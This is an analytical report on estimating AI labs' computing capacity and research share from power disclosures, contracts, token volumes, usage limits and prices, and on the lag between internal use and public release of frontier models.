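Epoch AI had to take Anthropic's power capacity from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts around that figure. Anthropic also uses a more varied mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. This gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 million to 1.72 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the memo's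 power figure, since raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

The spending figures suggest that OpenAI's memo overstated Anthropic's capacity, even though OpenAI wanted investors to see a lead and so had a reason to understate it. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Applying the spending ratio to OpenAI's chips would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Cheaper chips, a surge of new capacity late in the year, or an accounting mismatch could explain the difference.

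Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon supplies to Anthropic, makes the low figure of 730,000 H100-equivalents hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents is probably Anthropic's as well. If so, the low figure would leave only 60,000 elsewhere, although Anthropic also rents large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. Rainier is therefore good evidence for a minimum, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the total was 1.0 million or 1.7 million. It also isn't a wholly independent check, because Epoch AI used Rainier's size to set the Trainium2 share.

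The estimates for the two companies also differ slightly in coverage, because Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their customers. Anthropic pays for these chips, which made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025. The research shares from the accounts (50% for OpenAI and 60% for Anthropic) imply about 870,000 H100-equivalents of research compute at OpenAI and 710,000 at Anthropic, a smaller gap than the one between their totals.

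### Labs inside larger companies

The width of Epoch AI's intervals depends on how cleanly each lab's chips can be separated from everyone else's.

| Lab, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom of interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.64m | 0.59m–0.79m | 1.3 | Chip counts at known sites |
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | 1.8 | Its own power disclosure |
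| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | 2.0 | A rival's power estimate |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m | 2.5 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61m–1.64m | 2.7 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, but its own compute is still fairly easy to estimate. At the end of 2025 nearly all of it was at two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and Epoch AI assumes that no one else used them. SpaceX has published chip counts for both campuses.

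Google and Meta have many other uses for their chips, and even the number they own is an estimate. Nvidia says its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts for how much each company invests. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure would have made Nvidia chips a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing investment.

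For Google, these methods give 4.98 million H100-equivalents owned and 3.42 million installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. DeepMind's models run on both sides of that divide. The Cloud half includes business use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, alongside chips that Google rents to outsiders such as Anthropic. The other half covers DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini, but also advertising, maps, translation and much else. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind:

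$$3.42\text{m} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.6\text{m}$$

Epoch AI says those two percentages involve significant guesswork, and the evidence for them conflicts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. If Cloud takes half, DeepMind's training would use about 80% of the rest, leaving about 10% of Google's total for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else. Alphabet, Google's parent, also reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research. If half of that paid for compute at Google's low internal costs, DeepMind would have had over a million H100-equivalents for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too many.

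Meta's chips also run the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. These systems are large AI models, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. That puts only a weak upper limit on the lab's share, because the core business also buys things other than AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of capital spending went on AI and 51% went to the core business, recommenders might account for as little as 30% of the AI spending. In an estimate it calls "vibe-sy", Epoch AI allots about half of Meta's working chips to the lab, within a range of 33% to 80%.

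Even an exact count of DeepMind's chips would not settle how much of its compute counts as frontier research. If its researchers improve a model that also ranks advertisements, some of the compute they use serves both research and ordinary product work. A forecaster has to estimate DeepMind's share of Google's compute and then research's share of DeepMind's, and the errors in the two estimates compound.

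### Compute contracts as an early warning

Labs sign for compute long before they use it, so contracts ought to reveal growth in advance. Anthropic's contracts are unusually well documented, but press totals for them vary enormously. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September 2026 on the confidential draft of the prospectus, gives "at least $518 billion". The parts it lists add up to that figure:

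| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2bn |
| Google | $111.1bn |
| Amazon | $110bn |
| xAI | up to $84.5bn |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn |
| AMD | over $20bn |

The "at least" is misleading because the xAI figure is a maximum, and Anthropic can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice. The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up the 80% that Anthropic largely has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

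When the prospectus became public in October, Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion in deals, with $417 billion starting in 2026 or 2027 and another $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. Downing and Mowshowitz both put the total at about $800 billion.

New deals explain some of the spread. As of early November, the minimum payments were $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and the ceiling on the deals with SpaceX, xAI's parent, was $120.5 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. These changes add about $60 billion to the September figures. Leases probably explain more of the spread. By 30 June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. A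 prospectus can list such leases separately from other purchase commitments, so it is easy to miss some or count some twice.

Anthropic gave its own total for compute commitments in an amendment of 2 November, filling in a number that its October filing had left blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that figure as $895.4 billion. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

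The timetable is more useful for forecasting than the total. About half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is about 1.8 times Anthropic's compute expenses for the third quarter, which ran at an annual rate of $39 billion. Payments due and recorded expenses don't match exactly, but a large rise in total compute seems very likely.

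The later commitments are less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in commitments that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of this falls before October 2027. The SpaceX deals, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, are a nearer risk because either side can give notice in early 2027. But Anthropic may well need more compute than it has ordered. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If growth is stronger than that, Anthropic has to find more compute at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

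How soon a lab gets working chips from a contract depends mostly on whether the data centre already exists. Anthropic's first SpaceX deal, signed in May 2026, gave it access to Colossus 1, and the capacity arrived over May and June. Its deal with Google and Broadcom, made a month earlier, covers about 3.5 gigawatts that will arrive from 2027 through 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

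Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud company, falls between these two. In 2025 Meta agreed to rent $14.2 billion of capacity through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the agreement's quarterly average.

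Chips can also sit unused after delivery. Epoch AI assumes that chips start working half a quarter to two quarters after they are sold. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and was done "within weeks" by the end of that year. Overheating racks reportedly held up many early GB200 installations for months.

### Whether hardware reveals its use

Much of the evidence suggests that labs don't train models on one kind of chip and serve customers on another, so an outsider probably can't use a list of chip purchases to work out what share of a lab's computing capacity goes to research. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and it told investors that this took years of investment. A lab would have little use for such software if each type of chip were good for only one job.

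Sites can change use as well. xAI built Colossus 1 for itself, but in May 2026 the whole site passed to Anthropic, which can use it for training or to serve customers. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 while renting part of the site to Anthropic. A forecaster who had labelled Colossus 2 a "Grok training cluster" would have been right about only some of the chips, and could not have discovered the split from the hardware alone.

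The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips linked by a very fast network, and a lab whose chips are spread across many small sites would struggle to carry one out. A huge connected site therefore shows that such a run is possible, but it is weak evidence that one is taking place. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models, yet the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. Small sites are likewise weak evidence that a lab is only serving customers, because they can also do the inference that reinforcement learning needs.

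Contracts sometimes reveal more than hardware about how chips are used. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, outsiders can tell from the business arrangement that the chips are used for customer inference and that OpenAI cannot move them to research. If OpenAI controlled the same chips, outsiders could not tell from the hardware what they were used for.

### How far a forecaster can rely on physical evidence

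A power disclosure like OpenAI's is fairly direct evidence of total compute, since only the meaning of the figure and the chip mix have to be estimated. To estimate the share used for research, physical evidence has to be combined with other data, such as the spending split in the accounts or an estimate of how much compute customers use. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's research, about 900,000 H100-equivalents, comes from applying the spending split to the total, so it can't be used to check that split. Chip counts provide almost no evidence about the capability gap between unreleased and public models, because both can run on the same machines.

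Contracts can reveal planned capacity years ahead, but estimates of working capacity come out late. Epoch AI published its figures for December 2025 in September 2026. By then Anthropic had rented Colossus 1, which alone added about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Dividing a current estimate of research compute by the published total would therefore have overstated the research share.

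Epoch AI's estimates cover the five American labs with the most compute but, so far, no Chinese labs. Forecasters can't work out the missing labs' compute from worldwide chip sales, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, so a forecaster who assumed OpenAI had a fixed share of the total would underestimate its compute by more each year.

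Buildings and power supplies are hard to fake, but much of this evidence is a company's own description of them. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatt figure and its memo about Anthropic both helped persuade investors that OpenAI was ahead. Filed contracts are more reliable, though a headline total can still be inflated by including options and deals that either side can cancel. Payments due within a year and chips counted at a named site are the hardest figures to inflate in this way.

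## Usage volumes, prices and usage limits

Chip and power data give a lab's total compute. Subtracting the chips used to serve customers should leave roughly what the lab has for research, and Google publishes enough about its traffic for outsiders to try this calculation. The result is so imprecise that forecasters also look for clues in labs' usage limits and prices.

### From tokens to chips

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, a model runs through its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Each of these "active" parameters takes about two operations, so a model with 100 billion of them needs about 200 billion operations per token, and somewhat more when the prompt is very long. The number of chips needed to serve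 customers is then:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations per token}}{\text{peak operations per second of one chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The most recent total for all of Google's products comes from *I/O 2026* (2026), a speech by chief executive Sundar Pichai. In May 2026 Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10¹⁵) tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that.

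Google also gives a narrower figure every quarter, for tokens that pass through its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this figure rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) defines it as direct API use by customers, which leaves out Search and the Gemini app. In May the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of Google's total, so a forecaster who put the newer API figure into the formula would miss most of the traffic.

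### The remainder at Google

Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that grew at the worldwide rate of threefold a year, DeepMind had about 2.4 million by May 2026. Suppose the average token goes through a model with 100 billion active parameters and the chips run at 20% utilisation. Both numbers are guesses.

Serving 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month means processing 1.23 billion a second. At 200 billion operations per token, that takes 2.47 × 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 20% utilisation, serving the tokens takes about 624,000 H100-equivalents. That is 26% of DeepMind's compute, which leaves 74% for research.

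Other reasonable guesses give very different research shares:

| Active parameters | 10% utilisation | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 100 billion | 48% | 74% | 87% |
| 300 billion | impossible | 22% | 61% |

One case in the table is impossible because serving customers would take 56% more chips than DeepMind has. The other cases give research shares from 22% to 97%, so the table barely narrows the possible range. The chip count affects the result less than the other two inputs do. Scaling up both ends of Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind and keeping the middle assumptions for the other inputs gives a research share between 59% and 84%.

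Utilisation is hard to guess partly because reading and writing use chips differently. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, which keeps a chip busy, but it writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. Labs can also cache calculations and reuse them when an agent resends the same long document at every step. The repeated tokens then need very little computation, even if they still count towards the published volume.

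Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens in a little over two weeks. Faisal (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks*, lists its price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, the 100 trillion tokens could have brought in anything from $300 million, if all were read, to $1.5 billion, if all were written, or less than $300 million with heavy caching. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) also makes the point that revenue depends on the mix of tokens, and the compute used depends on it too.

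The remainder also includes chips held for peak traffic, because a lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour and the formula uses average traffic. If Google's peak is 1.5 times its average, customers need 936,000 H100-equivalents at that hour, and the maximum share available for research drops from 74% to 61%. At quieter times the spare chips might run experiments or sit idle, but the subtraction counts them as research either way.

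Staff use may cause a smaller error in the other direction. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May. Pichai said top companies process about one trillion. The May rate is about 3% of Google's total, but it isn't clear whether the total includes it. If it does, the calculation counts some internal inference as customer inference. The error is minor at 3%, but it could grow, because Pichai also said the internal figure was doubling every few weeks.

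### Testing the method on Anthropic

Anthropic's filing can be used to test these assumptions, because its accounts suggest a research share of 67% to 73%. The test also requires Anthropic's token volume, which is missing but can be estimated from revenue and an average price. Pichai claimed in May that companies using a trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost less than half as much as comparable models. That is a saving of about $3.40 per million tokens moved, so those companies were paying roughly $3.40 to $7 per million.

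At $5 per million tokens, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion corresponds to 2.3 quadrillion tokens. With the same 100 billion active parameters and 20% utilisation, serving them would take about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's fleet had also grown by half since December, to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, serving would use 8% of it. The token method therefore gives a research share of 92%, far above the share in the accounts.

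Either Anthropic's average token takes more than three times as much compute as assumed, or its customers use many more tokens than its revenue suggests. Both are probably partly true, since subscribers can get far more tokens per dollar than API customers and free users pay nothing. Applying the same correction to Google would leave at most about 15% of DeepMind's compute for research. That is hard to believe, because Google had started its most ambitious training run by July, so its average token probably takes much less compute than Anthropic's. Much of Google's traffic comes from AI answers in Search, for which a small model is often enough.

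### Using volumes to track change

Volumes are more useful for tracking a lab over time, because a wrong guess about model size matters less if it is wrong by the same factor each quarter. Suppose customers use 30% of the chips at Halden, the invented lab, and over the next quarter its traffic rises by 40% and its total compute by 20%. If each token takes as much compute as before, customers now use 35% of the chips. But if better software cuts the compute per token by a fifth, their share falls to 28%.

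Such savings are common. Google said in July 2026 that the cost of responses in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, was at its lowest since launch (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in the year to October, but the compute behind it quite possibly grew much less.

User counts are a worse guide to usage than token counts. Monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 400 million to 900 million in the year to May 2026, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. A company's market share can also fall without a drop in its usage. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026. If total American prompts grew by 40% over those months, ChatGPT's volume stayed the same. Prompts also vary in size, from a one-line question to an hour of work by an agent.

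### Usage limits

Labs cap how much each customer can use within a period. A cap may be tight because demand exceeds supply, a few people are exploiting a flat monthly price, or one model is very expensive to run, though people often take it as a sign that research gets priority for the chips.

These causes should produce somewhat different patterns. A general shortage should produce limits that are tightest at busy hours and loosen when new chips arrive. Limits aimed at heavy users of a flat-rate plan should not affect the API, since API customers pay for every token. A costly model should have a lower cap than the other models on the same plan. If the lab is using the chips for research, limits might tighten when a big training run starts, without any surge in customers. The last pattern is the hardest to spot, because labs seldom announce when their training runs start.

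In March 2025, OpenAI's new image generator became so popular that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its GPUs were "melting". OpenAI temporarily limited image generation while it made the feature more efficient. This is evidence of a sudden surge in demand for one compute-intensive feature. It is only weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI kept for research, though the company evidently did not move enough chips to image generation to avoid the limits.

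Anthropic gave a different explanation in July 2025, when it announced weekly limits for subscribers from the end of August. It said some people were running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. One user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Those details are consistent with some users exploiting a flat price, although a lab with plenty of idle chips would have had less reason to impose limits.

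The clearest case of a shortage came in May 2026. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic had to ration access as demand soared. On 6 May, the day Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported the Colossus 1 deal, Anthropic doubled paying subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code. It also stopped lowering Pro and Max subscribers' limits at peak hours and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic credited the increases to the SpaceX deal and other recent compute deals.

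Anthropic raised its usage limits immediately, but the new chips at Colossus 1 were only due "within the month", so it must have had spare capacity or been willing to take chips from other work for a few weeks. Limits therefore depend partly on how much compute a lab expects to have. The size of an increase is also a poor measure of the compute added. Colossus 1 added the equivalent of less than a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, yet the Claude Code limit doubled. A lab can raise limits by more than its compute grows if most subscribers never reach them.

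Anthropic's old peak-hour restriction on subscribers is modest evidence that it was protecting computing capacity for research. If it had been willing to pause enough experiments at busy times, it might not have needed the restriction. However, switching chips between research and serving customers every day is difficult, especially during a large training run, so the restriction may have been due more to engineering constraints than to Anthropic's priorities.

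Google did not say why it tightened access to Gemini in October 2026. From 9 October, free accounts lost the Flash and Pro models and kept only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three. Four days later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which consumers could use only on paid plans. Google had described itself as "supply constrained" in July, so it may have needed chips for the launch. It may also have wanted free users to start paying. Subscriptions to its expensive AI Ultra plan had more than doubled by early December, but the new models alone could explain that increase.

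In these episodes, no company cited research's need for chips as a reason. That omission isn't evidence that research played no part, since few companies would tell paying customers that research had taken priority over them.

### Prices

If chips are scarce, a lab can raise its prices until demand matches supply. Serving customers uses chips that the lab could have used for research, so a high price might mean that the lab values its research highly. It might equally mean that the model is expensive to run or that customers have no good alternative.

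The price of GPT-4.5 did reflect cost and scarcity. When OpenAI released the model in February 2025, it charged API customers $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written. GPT-4o, its main model at the time, cost $2.50 and $10. Altman called GPT-4.5 "giant" and expensive, and said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs and would have to delay it for subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. The price would have been much harder to interpret without that explanation.

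A forecaster could not tell from list prices alone that Anthropic restricts one of its models. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the same list price for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is restricted, and Claude Fable 5.1, which is not: $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it used too many chips, charging more would have been an obvious way to reduce demand. The equal prices suggest another reason, such as the risk of misuse.

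Prices can also be far above the cost of serving. If the 85% margin in Anthropic's prospectus refers to serving customers, as seems likely, Anthropic could halve every price and still keep 70% of its revenue after serving costs. With a margin that large, its prices depend heavily on what customers will pay and what rivals charge.

Competition can push prices down even when chips are short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI made these cuts in a year when Google was short of capacity and Anthropic was paying extra for chips at short notice. OpenAI may have had more chips to spare than its rivals, but wanting to win customers back from Anthropic would explain the cuts equally well.

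Price differences for the same model are more informative because the model's quality is fixed. Labs can charge extra for faster replies, and part of that premium covers the higher cost of producing them. A chip normally works on many customers' requests at once, so each fetch of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them. Handling fewer requests at a time makes each reply faster but yields fewer tokens per chip. This extra cost doesn't change much from week to week, so a sudden rise in the premium would suggest a shortage.

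In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering half-price processing to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. These batch discounts let a lab fill quiet hours, which makes the most sense if research isn't already using them. If a lab withdrew its discount while its other prices stayed the same, research might have begun to use those hours, though enough new customers in other time zones would have the same effect.

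### What executives say about scarce chips

In July 2026 an analyst asked Google how it divided compute between search, model training and its cloud business. Pichai replied that Google starts with what it needs to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the frontier, then considers core products such as Search and YouTube, along with Google Cloud (transcript in Statementdog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Within Cloud, running Google's own models takes priority. Techzine's headline, *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*, is a fair summary.

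Research can have first claim on chips without getting the most. In the same answer, Pichai said compute was "primarily going" to core products for consumers and businesses. Suppose Halden has 100,000 chips and always gives research the first 30,000, a 30% share. If a delayed delivery leaves it with only 80,000, research still gets 30,000 and its share rises to 37.5%. Pichai's statement about priority is therefore better evidence of who would lose chips in a shortage than of research's share.

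Google's spending supports what Pichai said. It planned to rent outside capacity in the third quarter to serve some very large cloud customers, even though this would reduce Cloud's profit margin. It could have moved chips from research instead, so the decision to rent suggests that it valued those chips in research at more than the rental price, although Pichai also expected the customers' multi-year contracts to repay the cost. A decision that costs money is stronger evidence than a statement alone. Pichai had a reason to stress research, because investors on the call were worried that Gemini was falling behind. But telling cloud customers that they come later could also put some of them off.

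Altman published a more detailed order of priority in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5 had increased demand. Existing paying ChatGPT users came first, then API customers up to the capacity already allocated to them, then free users, and finally new API demand. He did not say where research ranked, so the list doesn't show whether OpenAI had taken chips from research to serve customers or was only dividing up the capacity that research didn't use.

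Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic made the SpaceX deal to raise subscribers' limits. But moving customers to Colossus 1, the leased site, could also free other machines for research. Elon Musk said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. His account is consistent with the company prioritizing research at Colossus 2, but it doesn't show how many chips research was using there.

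### Weighing volumes, limits and prices

Token volumes are only moderately direct evidence of how much compute goes to customer inference. A forecaster has to guess the model size and utilisation to convert them, and then needs a separate estimate of total compute to work out the research share. Google publishes its API figure within a month of the end of each quarter, but its last total for all products dates from May. The Anthropic comparison shows that Google's figures can't stand in for those of other labs. The counts are probably accurate, but Google chooses which ones to publish, and a model that writes longer answers raises the volume even if it has no new users. Forecasters can reasonably use token volumes to revise an existing estimate of the research share by a few percentage points when traffic grows much faster or slower than capacity.

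Usage limits are a timelier signal than usage volumes or prices, because customers notice a change the day it takes effect. They are available for every lab that sells capped subscriptions, but they provide no information about models that only staff can use. A lab can't easily fake a limit, but it can give a flattering reason for one. Limits are good evidence of a computing shortage when they tighten at peak hours and loosen as chips arrive. They are weak evidence that internal research caused the shortage, unless they tighten without a new product or a surge in demand.

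Prices are the least direct signal, because cost, scarcity, competition and willingness to pay all affect them. List prices are public and up to date for nearly every model on sale, but large customers may negotiate undisclosed discounts, and a lab can keep prices low for months to gain customers. A price cut alone is not a good reason to change an estimate of the research share. A change in the premium for faster responses or the discount for slower ones deserves a little more attention, particularly if the lab also tightens its usage limits.

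## The delay between internal use and public release

Release dates are better evidence than prices or usage limits of how good a lab's unreleased models are, because the delay between a model's first internal use and its public release roughly measures how many months the lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. However, labs almost never disclose when they first used a model internally, although they publicise the date of its general release.

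### Where the clock starts and stops

The earliest starting point anyone uses for measuring the delay is the end of training, which can mean the end of pretraining or the end of post-training. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then turns it into a useful assistant. Post-training can last months, and a lab may continue it after staff have started using the model.

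Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The delay between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine months if he meant the October one. He didn't make clear which version he meant or whether "training" included post-training.

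First internal use can also have more than one date, because some staff get a model before others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before allowing internal use of Astra. OpenAI then restricted the model for an initial period before offering it more widely to staff as a coding agent. The lag depends on whether restricted or wider use counts as the start, and OpenAI gives no date for either.

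Many labs give outside testers or chosen customers limited access to a model before its public release. The time between that access and the release is a minimum for the lag, since a lab must have a model before it can share it, but the true lag could be much longer.

The public release date can also be unclear. OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026, but only organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it at first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to get it in "the coming days". Release dates can vary by country as well. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that companies have sometimes launched models later in the EU and UK, or not at all. To estimate the capability gap, a forecaster should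 use the date when ordinary customers in any country could first buy access to the model.

### The dated cases

Most of the usable dates come from outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list and a person spot-checked it, so entries could contain errors. The table below combines some of the list's dates with dates from labs and their executives.

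| Model | Earliest known date | What happened then | General release | Lag from that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Pretraining ended | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January–April 2024 | "Training" | June or October 2024 | 2–9 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | METR received a version | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | UK government testers received a version | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
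| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | UK government testers began work | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | Apollo Research received a version | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Staff began using an early version | None | 284 days by 5 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | SecureBio began testing | April 2026 | At least 7 days |
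| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI tightened security on a model already in training | September 2026 | At least 27 days |

Only the entry for Mythos Preview starts from the lab's own date for first internal use. The other entries have different starting points, which account for much of the apparent fall in the lag from seven months for GPT-4 to a week or two for the Claude models of 2025. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining, while Sonnet 4.5's seven days run from when government testers received a version, on what Anthropic called "fairly short notice". The seven days are better evidence of how late Anthropic brought in the testers than of when its own staff started using the model.

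The delay for GPT-5.5 could also be counted from the end of pretraining, which Argus Report, a much weaker source than a system card, dates to 24 March 2026. That would make the delay nine days longer, but nine days is very little time for post-training, so either the date is wrong or SecureBio tested a version with little post-training.

Occasionally a system card also lets readers estimate the maximum delay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, as June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so staff can't have used a version with all of that data for more than about three months. They may have used earlier versions for longer, because a lab can add recent data late in training.

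### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to make sure the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, 19 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, then its best public model.

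In tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic published the model's system card but didn't put the model on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic says it was not obliged to hold the model back under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. A forecaster who used that policy to predict the release would therefore have been wrong.

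Anthropic's first public model of this class, Claude Fable 5, went on sale on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes a new model, distinct from Mythos Preview, in two configurations with the same weights, or learned parameters. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 to everyone with extra classifiers. These programs detect requests in risky areas and block them or pass them to the older Opus 4.8.

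The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models immediately for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were, and Fable 5 went offline until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

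The lag therefore depends heavily on what counts as the release:

| From first internal use of Mythos Preview until | Days |
|---|---|
| Selected partners could use it (7 April) | 42 |
| Fable 5 went on sale (9 June) | 105 |
| Fable 5 returned after the export controls (1 July) | 127 |
| Mythos Preview itself went on general sale | No end date; 284 by 5 December |

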